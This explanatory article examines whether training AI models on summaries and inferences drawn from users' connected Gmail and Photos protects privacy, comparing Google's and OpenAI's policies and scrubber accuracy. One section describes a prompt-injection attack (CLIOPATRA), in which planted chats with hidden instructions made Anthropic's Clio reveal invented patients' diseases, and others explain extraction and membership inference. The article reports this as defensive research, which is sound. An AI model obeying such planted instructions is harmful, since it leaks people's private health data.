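# Training AI Models on Inferences About Users Instead of Their Raw Data

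## What companies train on when they do not train on raw data

AI assistants such as Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT can search a person's email, photos and files to answer questions, once that person connects them. The companies behind these assistants also train new models partly on records of how people use the existing ones. Together, these practices raise the question of whether the contents of one person's inbox can end up in a model that everyone uses.

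Some companies say they train only on material that a model has drawn from a user's inbox, not on the inbox itself. *Raw data* here means what a person wrote, received or stored, such as emails, photos, files and chat messages. *Derived data* means anything a model produces from raw data, such as a summary, an excerpt or an answer. An *inference* is a kind of derived data. It is a conclusion about a person that a model draws from the data, even if nobody wrote it down.

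The clearest public case is Personal Intelligence, which connects Gemini to a user's other Google apps. Woodward (2026) announced it on January 14 in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* as a test version, off by default, for paying subscribers in the United States. By July, according to Google's *Personal Intelligence* page, the company was rolling it out to adults with personal accounts worldwide, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria. The list of apps has grown and now includes Gmail, Drive, Photos, YouTube, contacts and Google Wallet, with details of bank accounts that users link through outside services. Stein (2026) announced on November 23, in *A more tailored Google Search that’s uniquely yours*, that Google was extending the version in Google Search to Wallet, Drive and the Gemini app.

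### What Google says it trains on

Woodward wrote in the launch post that Gemini "doesn't train directly on your Gmail inbox or Google Photos library", and that Google trained on "limited info", such as a user's prompts and the model's responses. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), a Google white paper from the same month, lists prompts and responses along with the summaries, excerpts and inferences that help Gemini answer.

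The fullest statement is on Google's help page *About personalization with Connected Apps*, which Google revises without dating. As of November 10, 2026, the page said that Google does not train "directly" on Gmail and the other Workspace apps, on Wallet, or on images and audio from Photos. It said that Google does train on "summaries, excerpts, generated media, and inferences" from the user's relevant media, emails, files and transactions, but that when an email or file is brief, or particularly relevant to the request, "the summary may just be the email or file".

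The word "directly" limits Google's denial to feeding whole inboxes and photo libraries into training. On this wording, an email that Gemini never retrieves is not used for training, but one it retrieves to answer a question can be, usually in condensed form and sometimes whole.

While standing in line at a tire shop, Woodward asked Gemini for the license plate number of the family minivan, and Gemini found it in a Google Photos picture. Woodward explained that Google trains its systems to understand that they can find a plate number when a user asks, not to learn the number itself. The company uses the prompt and the response only after taking steps to "filter or obfuscate" personal data. Since the response in this case was the plate number, whether the model trains on it depends on the filter.

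### From a request to a training set

An invented email makes the steps easier to follow. Joan Pruitt, who has connected Gmail to Gemini and left her activity settings on, receives this:

> Dear Joan Pruitt, Dr. Bassett is away on Tuesday, March 9. We have moved your appointment at Marlow Street Kidney Clinic to Thursday, March 18, at 8:40 a.m. Please bring your home blood pressure readings. To change the time, call 555-0142.

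A few days later she opens the Gemini app, says she wants to visit Denver the week of March 15, and asks whether she has any medical appointments then.

Gemini cannot read all of Joan's data at once, because a model works from a *context window*, the text it can use while it writes. At launch, Gemini's window held 1 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and Venkatachary notes that a user's emails and photos often exceed that by orders of magnitude. Gemini therefore starts by sending queries to the connected apps, which return items that match the request in meaning as well as in wording. In a step Google calls "context packing", the system then picks out the useful pieces and condenses them to fit the window. This process creates much of the derived data before Joan sees any of the answer.

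Her question could leave behind all of the following:

| Type of derived data | What it might contain in Joan's case |
|---|---|
| Summary | Joan Pruitt's kidney clinic appointment with Dr. Bassett has moved from March 9 to March 18 at 8:40 a.m. |
| Excerpt | "We have moved your appointment at Marlow Street Kidney Clinic to Thursday, March 18" |
| Inference | Joan is probably under long-term care for kidney disease. |
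| Answer | Yes, your kidney clinic appointment is now on Thursday the 18th at 8:40 a.m. You could go to Denver from Monday to Wednesday, or fly out after the appointment. |
| Reasoning trace | Search mail for appointments, March 15 to 21. The clinic moved her from the 9th to the 18th. Home blood pressure readings suggest regular monitoring, so she should not skip this visit. Offer dates around it. |

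A reasoning trace is the working text that a model writes on the way to its answer. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists "model thinking steps" among the data Google collects, alongside chat summaries and "personalised insights". According to the help pages, the training data includes information about how the models generated their responses. Generated media, the remaining item on Google's list, would matter more if Joan had asked for a picture based on her photo library.

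The email does not mention kidney disease or long-term care. Google aims to keep Gemini from making assumptions about health and other sensitive matters unprompted, though Gemini will discuss them when the user asks, and Joan did ask about medical appointments. The inference could also be false. Perhaps she is being assessed as a kidney donor for her brother. Venkatachary concedes that the system makes such mistakes, and gives the example of a user it takes for a heavy metal fan because of concert tickets that were a present for someone else. A wrong inference is still derived data, and it can pass through the rest of the pipeline with the correct ones.

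In an April 2026 copy of its help page for the Search version, Google says it then takes steps to "reduce personal information" in these interactions before training on them, except where it needs the data to deal with abuse or harm. For Gemini, an unofficial June copy of Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* says that Google either reduces personal information or applies techniques "like differential privacy", a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect a result. This wording does not specify which interactions get which treatment.

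A commitment to reduce personal information is weaker than a commitment to remove it. Suppose the filter does the simplest thing it can and strips out names and telephone numbers. Joan's summary loses two names but keeps the kidney clinic, the two dates and the hour, and the inference loses one word. Google advises people not to connect apps containing personal or confidential information that they would not want it to use for training, but this advice is hard to follow when the app is an email inbox.

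Human reviewers, including outside contractors, also look at a subset of interactions. They judge whether the responses were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. Before contractors see an interaction, Google disconnects it from the user's account and reduces the personal information in it. What they see can include summaries, excerpts and inferences from emails and files, and here too a short email, such as Joan's of about forty words, may appear in full. Reviewers see summaries and inferences based on a user's photo library, but not the photos themselves unless the user sends feedback or Google is investigating abuse.

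Whatever Google selects after these steps goes into a training set. What that set contains about Joan depends on how often Gemini retrieved the clinic's email, how much it condensed the email, and what the filter missed. The email's contents can also enter the set more than once, since every new question involving March 18 may produce another summary and another answer.

### Answering, remembering and training

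Google's pages cover three different uses of derived data, and it is easy to run them together.

When Gemini answers Joan's question, the clinic's email is temporarily in the context window but doesn't change the model. The next user gets the same model, without any of Joan's text in the context window.

Memory lasts longer, because with the Memory setting on, Gemini draws insights from past chats and uses them in new ones. If Joan asks for dinner recipes in May, Gemini may use the earlier mention of the kidney clinic to suggest something low in salt. The model itself still doesn't change, because a memory is stored text about one person that the system places in the context window when that person returns. Google lets eligible users view a summary of Gemini's insights about them and correct or delete entries.

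Training changes the model that everyone uses. Joan can delete a line from her memory summary, but a trained model has no line about her that she or Google could find and delete.

Data from one of these uses can end up in another. An answer becomes a record in the user's activity history, and that record may become training data. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT FAQs* states that the company may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if the user has left the relevant setting on.

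Advertising is separate from all three uses. Sood (2026) reported in October, in *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos*, that Google may now personalize ads with Gmail, Drive and Photos content that a user has chosen to connect to a service that carries personalized ads, such as Search. Google says that it does not use chats in the Gemini app to show ads. A company could stop all training on derived data and still use it to choose ads, or stop using it for ads and still train on it.

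### How training changes a model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called *weights*. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually come next.

Take the words "Marlow Street" from Joan's email, and suppose that the model gives "Kidney" a probability *p* of 0.01 as the next word. The training program computes a penalty, the *loss*, equal to −ln *p*, which here is about 4.6. Had the model given the word a probability of 0.5, the loss would have been about 0.7. The program then calculates, for every weight, how a tiny change in it would change the loss, and nudges each weight in the direction that lowers it:

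new weight = old weight − η × (rate of change of the loss with respect to that weight)

The learning rate, η, is a small number that sets the size of the nudge. The program repeats this step over an enormous number of tokens. Most nudges fit the model to patterns that hold across many texts, such as that clinics reschedule appointments or that a weekday often precedes a date, but some fit it to details that are true of only one text.

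OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* divides the work into preparing the data, pre-training and post-training. Pre-training uses a vast body of general text. Post-training uses smaller, selected datasets to shape how the model behaves, and includes *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model on such a dataset. Google does not specify in its help pages at which stage it uses summaries and inferences, or in what form. These details could affect how much of a user's data the model retains. If a developer trains a model to imitate the answer that Joan received, it trains the model to write "kidney clinic" and "Thursday the 18th". If the developer instead scores answers that the model writes and trains it on those scores, only the scores come from outside the model. The model would probably retain less of Joan's email this way, though her details may still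 be in the text it works from.

Researchers use a handful of terms for what can go wrong.

A model *memorizes* when it retains information specific to particular training examples, rather than general patterns. For example, a model has memorized Joan's appointment date if it completes "Joan Pruitt's appointment at Marlow Street Kidney Clinic is on" with the right date because that date was in its training data, rather than by a lucky guess.

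*Extraction* means getting a model to output what it has memorized. An attacker may know the start of a text and ask the model to continue it, or may know none of the text and sample large amounts of output, hoping to find something private. A model can memorize content that nobody has yet found a way to extract, so a failed attack is weak evidence that the model is safe.

*Membership inference* tests whether a record the tester already has was in a model's training data. One common approach uses *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, which is *e* raised to the average loss per token. If the model gives every token in a text a probability of 0.01, the perplexity is 100; at 0.5 it is 2. If Joan's summary has a much lower perplexity than similar summaries about invented people, the tester has some reason to think that the model trained on hers. A positive result can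 be damaging by itself, for example by revealing a person's diagnosis when the training set consists of messages from kidney patients.

A *canary* is an invented record that researchers plant in training data to measure leakage. They might insert "Ottoline Grebe's locker code is 7741 0926", train the model, and then compare its perplexity on that code with its perplexity on thousands of other random codes. No such person exists and the digits are random, so if the model has lower perplexity on the planted code than on the others, the text leaked through training.

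### The same email under other terms

If Joan had asked her question in the Gemini panel inside Gmail instead of the Gemini app, different rules would have applied. Google states in *Here's how we built Gmail to keep your data secure and private* (April 2026) that it does not train Gemini on personal emails, and that Gemini in Gmail processes what the user asks for and keeps nothing afterwards. Google gives the same assurance for Docs, Drive and its other office apps on the Workspace help page *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet*. That page makes an exception for data that someone with a personal account shares with the Gemini app or Search for Personal Intelligence. This data falls under the terms of those services, which may use it for training.

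Photos has a similar split. According to Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub*, the company does not train generative models outside Photos on users' personal data in Photos. Once a user connects Photos to another Google service, however, the company may train on summaries, inferences and generated media based on the user's library. These statements can all be true, but Google calls the assistant "Gemini" in each place, so a person who has read the reassuring page about Gmail could easily assume that it covers the app.

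ChatGPT can also connect to Gmail, but OpenAI says in its *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ* that it does not train its general models on data directly from connected Google apps "or derivations of that data". This commitment goes further than Google's because it covers summaries and inferences as well as the emails. The exceptions are conversations that the user submits as feedback, material that the user copies or uploads into the chat, and anything "included in ChatGPT's response".

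The last exception is broad. If Joan asks ChatGPT about her week in March, the useful part of the reply is the kidney clinic and the date, and both become available for training because they appear in the reply. An inference that ChatGPT draws but leaves out of its reply stays protected, though it would not be under Google's wording. If Joan turns off model improvement in her settings, OpenAI does not train on the app data even where it appears in the conversation.

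OpenAI trains on consumer conversations unless the user opts out. Its *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026) says that the company first takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information in its training datasets, a commitment similar to Google's. Business customers get stronger terms. OpenAI's *App security whitepaper* says that the company does not train on their app data by default, and that when ChatGPT looks something up in a company's files, the model receives only the retrieved snippets.

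The position is less clear for individuals who connect apps from companies other than Google. Under OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, the training setting applies to "eligible conversation content", and some apps carry extra restrictions that can exclude connected information. That wording does not settle whether eligible content includes a summary of a file from another storage service or an inference about the file's owner.

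## The main views on whether this protects people

Google trains on much of what Gemini draws from a connected inbox, while OpenAI promises, with exceptions, not to train on what ChatGPT draws from a connected Gmail account. How much that difference matters to Joan depends on what she objects to. She may worry that a future model will reveal her clinic appointment to a stranger. She may object to Google keeping and using a guess about her kidneys, regardless of who sees it. Or she may not mind either and still dislike helping to build a system that is good at guessing such details.

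Writers on the subject take four main positions. Few of them had Personal Intelligence in mind, so some of their arguments apply to it only loosely.

### Training for the skill, not the fact

The case for derived data as a real safeguard comes mostly from Google. "We don't train our systems to learn your license plate number," Woodward wrote of the family minivan. With the supporting points that Google makes elsewhere, the argument runs:

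1. Training is meant to teach a skill, such as finding a plate number in a photo library, and the skill is the same for every user.
2. A model can learn the skill without retaining the facts it practised on.
3. Summaries leave out most of a message, and filters then remove much of the personal detail that is left.
4. An assistant that works with personal data cannot improve much without records of real people using it.

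Therefore, training on condensed and filtered records protects people while still letting the assistant improve.

The claim that a model can train on facts without memorising them is plausible, but it depends on how the company formats its training records. Suppose thousands of people ask for their plate numbers. The request, the search and the form of the reply are much the same each time, but the numbers all differ, so knowing one doesn't help predict the next. If a record includes the text that Gemini retrieved, the model can copy the number from there. If it gives each of seven digits a probability of 0.99, the total loss is −7 ln 0.99, or about 0.07, which is so low that the number has almost no effect on the weights.

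Suppose the record holds only the prompt and the reply. The model then has no number to copy, and guessing at random gives each digit a probability of 0.1, for a total loss of about 16. Training can lower that loss only by making the model memorize the number. The reply therefore partly teaches the fact in this layout, while in the other it mostly teaches the skill. A filter that replaces the number with an invented one would avoid the problem if it detects that the real one is personal. Google does not publish the form of its training records, so outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to its practice.

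When Google saves a chat, it replaces the user's location with an area of more than three square kilometers that contains at least 1,000 users. Its promise to "reduce personal information" in summaries includes no such figure, so readers cannot check it in the same way.

The need for data from real use is easier to defend. Venkatachary lists mistakes that Gemini can make with personal data: it may suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left, recommend the sequel to a book the user returned, or mistake a mother for a grandmother. Woodward adds that it may assume a parent likes golf because they appear in hundreds of photos at a golf course, when they don't care for golf but have a son who plays. Developers could test for these mistakes with invented inboxes, but they would have to think of each mistake first. Google's *Generative AI and Privacy Policy Recommendations* (2024)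 argues more broadly that developers need personal data to build generative AI but can still limit the amount.

Still, OpenAI claims narrower rights to train on what ChatGPT derives from Gmail, although its exceptions let it learn from plenty of real use. That suggests an assistant can improve without training on every summary and inference, though perhaps more slowly.

Woodward also stresses that users choose whether to connect their apps. Since the emails and photos are already on Google's servers, connecting them sends nothing to a new company. But according to Google's privacy notice, Gmail and the other Workspace apps are available in Gemini only when the Keep activity setting is on, and Google may then train on the saved activity. Joan therefore can't have the assistant read her email without also allowing Google to train on her saved activity.

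### The private data in another form

Privacy scholars have worried for years about what companies infer from the information people disclose, such as kidney disease from a clinic appointment. Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, argue that AI and large-scale data analysis produce "non-intuitive and unverifiable inferences" about people's private lives, and that data protection law fails to protect people from the risks. An Oxford Internet Institute summary calls inferences "economy class" personal data because they get the least legal protection, even though they may now pose the greatest privacy and discrimination risks.

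*We should know all our data and profiles*, from the campaign group Privacy International, responds to the same concern by calling for people to have full access to the profiles companies hold on them, including derived and inferred data.

These writers were thinking of profiling and automated decisions, such as who gets a loan, more than of training language models. Applied to training, their reasoning becomes:

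1. What makes a record private is what others can learn from it about a person, whatever its wording.
2. A summary is useful to an assistant only if it keeps the point of the message, and the point is often the private part.
3. An inference can state something sensitive that the message only hinted at, or something false.
4. People seldom see the summaries and inferences that a company draws from their data, so they can seldom correct them.

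Therefore, replacing emails with summaries and inferences gives people little protection, and it sometimes leaves them worse off.

The argument is strongest for inferences. A filter for names and telephone numbers removes little from the inference about Joan's kidneys. If that inference is wrong, a reader can't tell from its wording, but someone reading the email could see how weak the evidence was.

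This objection is weaker for the inbox as a whole. Joan may have ten thousand emails, but Gemini never retrieves most of them, so Google never trains on them. Even the clinic's email loses its telephone number in the summary. A critic can fairly object that the facts that reach the training data are as private as ever, but far fewer reach it than if Google trained on everything.

Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), describes an everyday example in *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (Stanford HAI, 2025). Someone asks a chatbot for low-sugar or heart-friendly recipes, and the system classifies that person as having vulnerable health. "This determination drips its way through the developer's ecosystem," King says, until the person sees ads for medications and perhaps an insurer gets the information. King presents this as a realistic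 scenario, not a documented case. The harm also comes from storing and sharing the classification, which a company could do without training a model on it.

These critics want different things. King wants companies to ask users before training on their chats and to filter out personal information by default. EFF, the American digital rights group, believes that AI features that summarize a person's incoming messages should run on that person's own device. EFF makes this point about messaging in general, not training, but it is relevant to training because a company can't train on summaries that never leave the device.

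One reply to the critics comes from moral philosophy. *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* discusses the idea that someone who waives her right to privacy over some information also waives it over anything others infer from it. This idea has some merit. If Joan shows the email to a friend, the friend doesn't wrong her by guessing that she has kidney trouble.

But the friend has only had a thought, while a company that trains on the guess goes on to use it to benefit other customers. Joan can also waive only her own rights, and her inbox is full of other people's news. Google acknowledges in its privacy notice that Gemini processes personal data about others when, for example, a user asks it to summarize an email from a named contact. If Joan's brother writes to her about his failing kidneys, Gemini may draw conclusions about him even though he hasn't agreed to anything.

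### Only a provable limit counts

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue in *CLIOPATRA* that no filter can settle the matter, whereas both of the positions above allow that a better one might. They attacked Clio, the system Anthropic uses to study how people use its chatbot, Claude. In Clio, one model describes each chat while leaving out identifying details, and the system groups similar descriptions. Another model summarizes each group, and a third checks the summaries for private information. Clio produces reports rather than training data, but it relies on the same kind of protection as Google's pipeline, with more layers.

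The researchers planted chats containing hidden instructions and got a local copy of Clio to reveal the diseases of invented patients in up to 65% of cases. They concluded that "layering weak heuristic defenses does not compound into strong privacy". A heuristic defense usually works but comes with no guarantee.

Using several filters can protect people less than expected. If each of three filters misses one private detail in ten, and their misses are independent, only one detail in a thousand gets past all three. But if all three miss the same kind of detail, such as appointment times, or an attacker writes a text that gets past all of them, the figure may be closer to one in ten.

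The general argument is this:

1. A filter removes what its designers thought of as private, but an attacker can combine details that each look harmless.
2. Filters with a shared blind spot fail together, so adding more of them may not help much.
3. When testers fail to extract anything, they show only that their own methods failed.
4. Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect the result, whatever an attacker knows or tries.

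Therefore, only a mathematical limit of this kind entitles a company to assure people that its use of their data is safe.

When Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but questioned how feasible such an attack would be, and described better filters and tighter access as possible remedies. It later commissioned an outside audit, whose testers were "unable to reidentify any users or find any violation of our threat model". (A threat model is a description of the attackers that a system should withstand.) Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit left out an important kind of attacker. Anthropic has begun to let outside researchers run studies with Clio and has published some of the resulting summaries, which gives outsiders a reason to plant chats and a way to read the results. Annamalai and colleagues also argue that an audit is most informative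 when it assumes an attacker stronger than the most likely one.

Whether people need protection from unlikely attackers depends partly on how long the data will be exposed. A company can repair a filter after a break-in, but it can't call back a summary it has published or a model others have downloaded. The case for planning around the worst attacker is somewhat weaker for Gemini, because its weights stay with Google. The attack on Clio worked by reading the system's summaries directly, whereas someone querying a trained model has to recover the data through the weights. The argument against trusting filters therefore applies to training better than the 65% figure does.

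The harder problem for this position is that few systems meet its standard. Annamalai and colleagues concede that it is still unclear whether companies can use differential privacy at scale in systems like Clio. Differential privacy makes the results less useful, often most of all for unusual people and small groups, and there is no agreed way to choose how strict the limit should be. A provable limit can also be too loose. At the loosest setting the researchers tried, their attack still worked some of the time. Until someone solves these problems, a company that wants to learn from its users has to choose between a filter and no protection, and the filter is presumably better.

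Google accepts part of the argument. On its policy page *Protecting user privacy*, it says it is investing in differential privacy to help train its models, and it urges governments to promote such techniques. Kairouz, one of the three researchers, works at Google Research. The dispute is over whether protections without a proof are good enough in the meantime.

According to Google's privacy notice, the Gemini settings do not control whether Google turns chats into anonymized data for improving its services. Users lose little from this lack of control if the anonymization always works, but if it sometimes fails, they have no setting that would protect them.

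### A model practised in profiling

Even if every safeguard works and no future model reveals anything about Joan, Google will still have trained a model on many records in which an earlier model reads someone's email and infers something about that person. Some researchers think what AI can infer about people is a bigger problem than what it might leak.

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, come closest to saying so outright. They argue that research on privacy has fixed on models repeating their training data while neglecting what models can work out or look up. They sorted 1,322 papers on AI and privacy, from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, by the kind of incident each paper addressed:

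| Kind of incident | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A model reveals its training data | 48.4% |
| Chats become exposed through the provider, by a breach or under terms that users did not understand | 43.6% |
| A model infers personal traits from text or images | 5.8% |
| An assistant passes on private information while using tools or retrieved documents | 2.0% |
| A model gathers scattered public facts about someone | 0.2% |

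These figures measure research attention, not harm. Mireshghallah and Li suggest that a topic may attract papers because researchers have good tools for it. A small share of papers matters only if the neglected problems are serious, and the evidence they give for that is mainly examples, such as people uploading ordinary snapshots to ChatGPT in 2025 and finding that it could often identify where they were taken.

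*Beyond Memorization* (2023) explains that a model can leak only what was in its training data, but it can infer personal details from any text it is given, including text by people who have never used an AI product.

Harm can also follow when nobody repeats anything private. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) describes a cancer survivor in a country where people can legally withhold a past diagnosis from insurers. The survivor tells a chatbot, with its memory feature on, that they fear the cancer will return. Later, the chatbot helps them with an insurance form. It never mentions cancer, but its draft answers refer to regular hospital follow-ups and a career break for health reasons, and the insurer's software rates the survivor as a higher risk.

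KC and colleagues call this a *compositional* harm. Each step is lawful by itself, but together the steps carry information somewhere it should not have gone, and the harm would not have happened if any step had been missing. They draw on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, in which privacy depends on whether information moves in a way that follows the norms of the setting where someone shared it. What a person tells a chatbot for comfort belongs in a different setting from an insurance application. A filter that checked each step for a disclosed diagnosis would have found none.

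None of these authors argues that training on inferences makes models better at profiling. Their findings can, however, be combined with Google's own account of training into such an argument:

1. Models can infer personal traits from ordinary text, and people can suffer for it even if no record leaks.
2. Training makes a model better at whatever its training records show it doing, and these records show a model drawing conclusions about people from their private data.
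3. The improved skill works on anyone's data, not only on the data of those who supplied the records.
4. Filtering out names, or limiting each person's influence, leaves the skill intact.

Therefore, training on derived data could do its main harm even if nothing ever leaked.

If Woodward is right that the model learns the skill and not the fact, it matters a good deal what the skill is. Finding a license plate number seems harmless, but Venkatachary also praises Gemini 3 for getting better at "mapping familial relationships" and at recognizing a user's tastes. A stalker or an advertiser could use those abilities as well as a helpful assistant could.

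The second premise needs the most support. Models already learn a great deal about people from general pre-training text, so records from Personal Intelligence may add little. Training on those records may even make models more restrained, if Google rewards answers that avoid guessing at a user's health. The insurance example does not support the premise, because it relies on stored memory and would work the same way if Google never trained on another chat.

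This position also cannot rely fully on Mireshghallah and Li's view that leakage is the smaller problem. They say the risk of word-for-word repetition is overrated for pre-training, where a model usually sees a private detail only a few times among a vast amount of text. But they describe the risk of memorization as real for fine-tuning, because the model goes over smaller datasets more often, and they say these datasets often include material from users. Google does not specify at which stage it uses summaries and inferences, so their argument for playing down leakage may not apply to the ones about Joan.

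### Where the views are compatible

Leakage and profiling are separate questions, so a person can agree with Google about one and disagree about the other. A model could have learned nothing about Joan's appointment and still correctly infer from a stranger's clinic reminder that the stranger has kidney disease. Google would have kept its promise about the license plate, but the worry about profiling would remain. Someone who believes this describes Gemini should be fairly relaxed about extraction attacks but care a great deal about who can run the model on whose data.

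A strict mathematical limit could also satisfy Annamalai and colleagues without satisfying King. It would restrict what the finished model can reveal about Joan, but Google would still hold the summaries, contractors could still read some of them, and Joan might not have knowingly agreed to any of it.

There is also more common ground than the arguments suggest. Google admits that a summary may be the entire email, so it does not dispute that derived data can be private. King recommends filters, and what Annamalai and colleagues object to is relying on filters alone. Nobody in the debate proposes training on whole inboxes instead. Most of the disagreement is over how much protection the substitution adds, and it comes down to questions that evidence or law can help to answer:

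1. How much of a private message survives in its summary? Google's case needs most of the private detail to drop out, while its critics expect the assistant to keep exactly that detail because it is useful.
2. What do inferences reveal that the source never stated, and how often are they right?
3. What does a model memorize from rewritten text? If it retains a fact from a paraphrase as readily as from the original, then changing the words protects very little.
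4. Can anyone detect that a model trained on a particular person's data? If not, users and regulators have to take the company's word for what it did.
5. What does differential privacy guarantee, and does it leave a model good enough to be worth training?
6. Does the law treat an inference as personal data, and does Joan's permission to search her email extend to training on what the search produced?
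7. If Joan deletes the email, must the company also delete the inference, and can it do anything about a model that has already learned from it?
8. Do models get better at profiling people by training on inferences about them, or could they do it just as well already?

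## How much of a private message survives in its summary

A company that wants to learn from Joan's clinic email without keeping all of it has three usual tools. *PII scrubbing* masks or removes direct identifiers, such as names and telephone numbers (PII stands for personally identifiable information). Summarizing restates the message in fewer words. Aggregation combines data from many people and keeps only what they have in common. Applied to the email, or to Joan's question about it, the tools might leave the following:

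| Tool | What remains |
|---|---|
| PII scrubbing | Dear [NAME], [NAME] is away on Tuesday, March 9. We have moved your appointment at Marlow Street Kidney Clinic to Thursday, March 18, at 8:40 a.m. Please bring your home blood pressure readings. To change the time, call [PHONE]. |
| Summarizing | The user's kidney clinic appointment has moved from March 9 to March 18 at 8:40 a.m. |
| Aggregation | Users check for medical appointments before they plan a trip. |

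The scrubbed email doesn't name Joan, but a colleague who knows she had a medical appointment early on March 18 could guess the email is hers and so learn about the kidney clinic. The summary omits the doctor, the telephone number and the blood pressure readings. It keeps the clinic and the dates because they are the reason Gemini retrieved the email. The aggregated line fits thousands of people equally well.

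Google's pipeline for Personal Intelligence summarizes and then filters, so the error rates of summarizers and scrubbers matter most here.

### Scrubbing names and numbers

Software can easily find email addresses and telephone numbers because they follow fixed formats. Names and places have no fixed format, so the software has to work out from context whether "Marlow" is a person, a street or a clinic.

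Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, measured how much this matters. They took real medical and legal questions from Reddit and extended them into longer chats, in which invented users ask an assistant to find a nearby clinic, for example, or to write to their doctor. They then scrubbed the chats with Presidio, a widely used open-source tool from Microsoft. The medical and legal chats gave the same results:

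| Type of detail | Share that Presidio masked | Share of masks that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 100% | 100% |
| Telephone numbers | 99% | 99% |
| People's names | 100% | 69% |
| Locations | 62% | 56% |
| Dates | 100% | 13% |

Furukawa and Oprea write that nearly half of the locations stayed unmasked. That count includes some that Presidio masked under the wrong label, such as a street address tagged as a person's name. Excluding those, 38% of the locations stayed readable.

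Presidio also masked a lot of text that it should have left alone, including medication quantities that it mislabeled as dates. A model that Furukawa and Oprea trained on the scrubbed chats learned to write placeholder tags in its own replies. On medical tasks that called for personal details, only 64.3% of its replies were free of these tags, compared with 100% for a model trained on the original chats. A company that wants a useful assistant therefore has some reason to scrub lightly.

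OpenAI offers a newer scrubber, Privacy Filter, as a free download. It looks for eight kinds of detail: names, addresses, email addresses, telephone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, report its *recall*, the share of private details it finds, and its *precision*, the share of what it marks that really is private. They combine the two in a score called F1, which is high only if both are high:

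F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On a large set of invented texts in six languages, recall was 98.0% and precision 94.0%, for an F1 of 96.0%. Allowing for private details that the set's labels had missed raised the F1 to 97.4%.

On invented medical consultations and legal questions, the filter's recall fell to 79.5% and its F1 to 54.5%. F1 was low partly because this set counts only details about the person asking, so masking anyone else's name counts as an error. Further training on a tenth of the available examples raised F1 to 96.2%, so a company can get far better results by adapting the filter to its own data than by using it as supplied.

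A filter is less likely to catch every identifier in a message than to catch any given one. Joan's email contains two names and a telephone number. If a filter catches each with a probability of 0.98, and its misses are independent, it catches all three about 94% of the time. If the probability is 0.795, it catches all three about half the time. These estimates are rough because de Bourcy and colleagues measured recall per token, not per name.

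The filter also depends heavily on the surrounding words. It found 92% of telephone numbers that came just after a phrase such as "This is my home landline number", but only 32% of those that stood alone. For addresses, the figures were 41% and 21%. Condensed text may be harder to scrub than the original because a terse note in a reasoning trace can keep the number and drop the words that explain it.

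Independent tests found similar results. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) ran the filter on 32 benchmarks. On the invented medical consultations, the filter had a recall of 81.8% and an F1 of 46.4%, compared with an F1 of 27.3% for Presidio. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, found 94.9% of the private details when Uppala simply asked it to list them, so a larger model can catch more.

The filter's scores in other languages vary with the test. On general text not written to test privacy filters, Uppala measured F1 scores for people's names of 0.04 in Persian and 0.03 in Ukrainian. Even in English, the score was only 0.40. In OpenAI's own tests on invented private texts, the filter scored 0.88 in Arabic and 0.90 in Russian.

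Even if the filter scored perfectly, it would leave the kidney clinic in Joan's email, because none of its eight categories covers health. By design, it looks for details that identify a person and often preserves the surrounding context, which is what makes this email sensitive. De Bourcy and colleagues present the filter as one layer among several, and OpenAI says in its launch announcement that it is "not an anonymization tool".

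### Summarizing one conversation at a time

A summarizer could leave out the sensitive point as well as the name, but models don't do this reliably, even when told to protect privacy. *How Private are Language Models in Abstractive Summarization?* (Hughes, Ma and Aletras, 2024) tested six models on documents that included medical and legal records, using both instructions and fine-tuning to make the summaries more private. The models still frequently included identifying information, and people writing summaries with the same aim did significantly better.

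The best documented summarizing system in commercial use is Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. Since its output is usage reports and not training data, it is evidence only about what summaries retain. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A small model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user asked for, under instructions to omit identifying details.
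2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups similar answers into clusters.
3. The system drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model, under similar instructions, describes each remaining cluster from a sample of its answers.
5. Another model rates each description for privacy, and the system removes those that fail.

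Tamkin and colleagues illustrate this with chats from WildChat, a public collection. In one, a user asked how to make a father in a mod for the game Minecraft. The first model summarized this as a request for help creating a father character in Minecraft with the Custom NPCs mod, which is everything in the original request. The father and Minecraft disappeared only when Clio grouped the chat with others under the description "Assist with video game development, from coding to creative design".

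When Anthropic's staff compared 200 of these first summaries with the conversations behind them, they judged 96% to be accurate.

Before attacking their local copy of Clio, Annamalai and colleagues ran its first stage on 100 invented medical chats to measure how often ordinary summaries retain sensitive facts. With Claude 3 Haiku, the small model from Anthropic's original setup, 49% of the summaries included the patient's disease, 53% the gender and 22% the age. With three other small models, 39% to 73% of the summaries included the disease.

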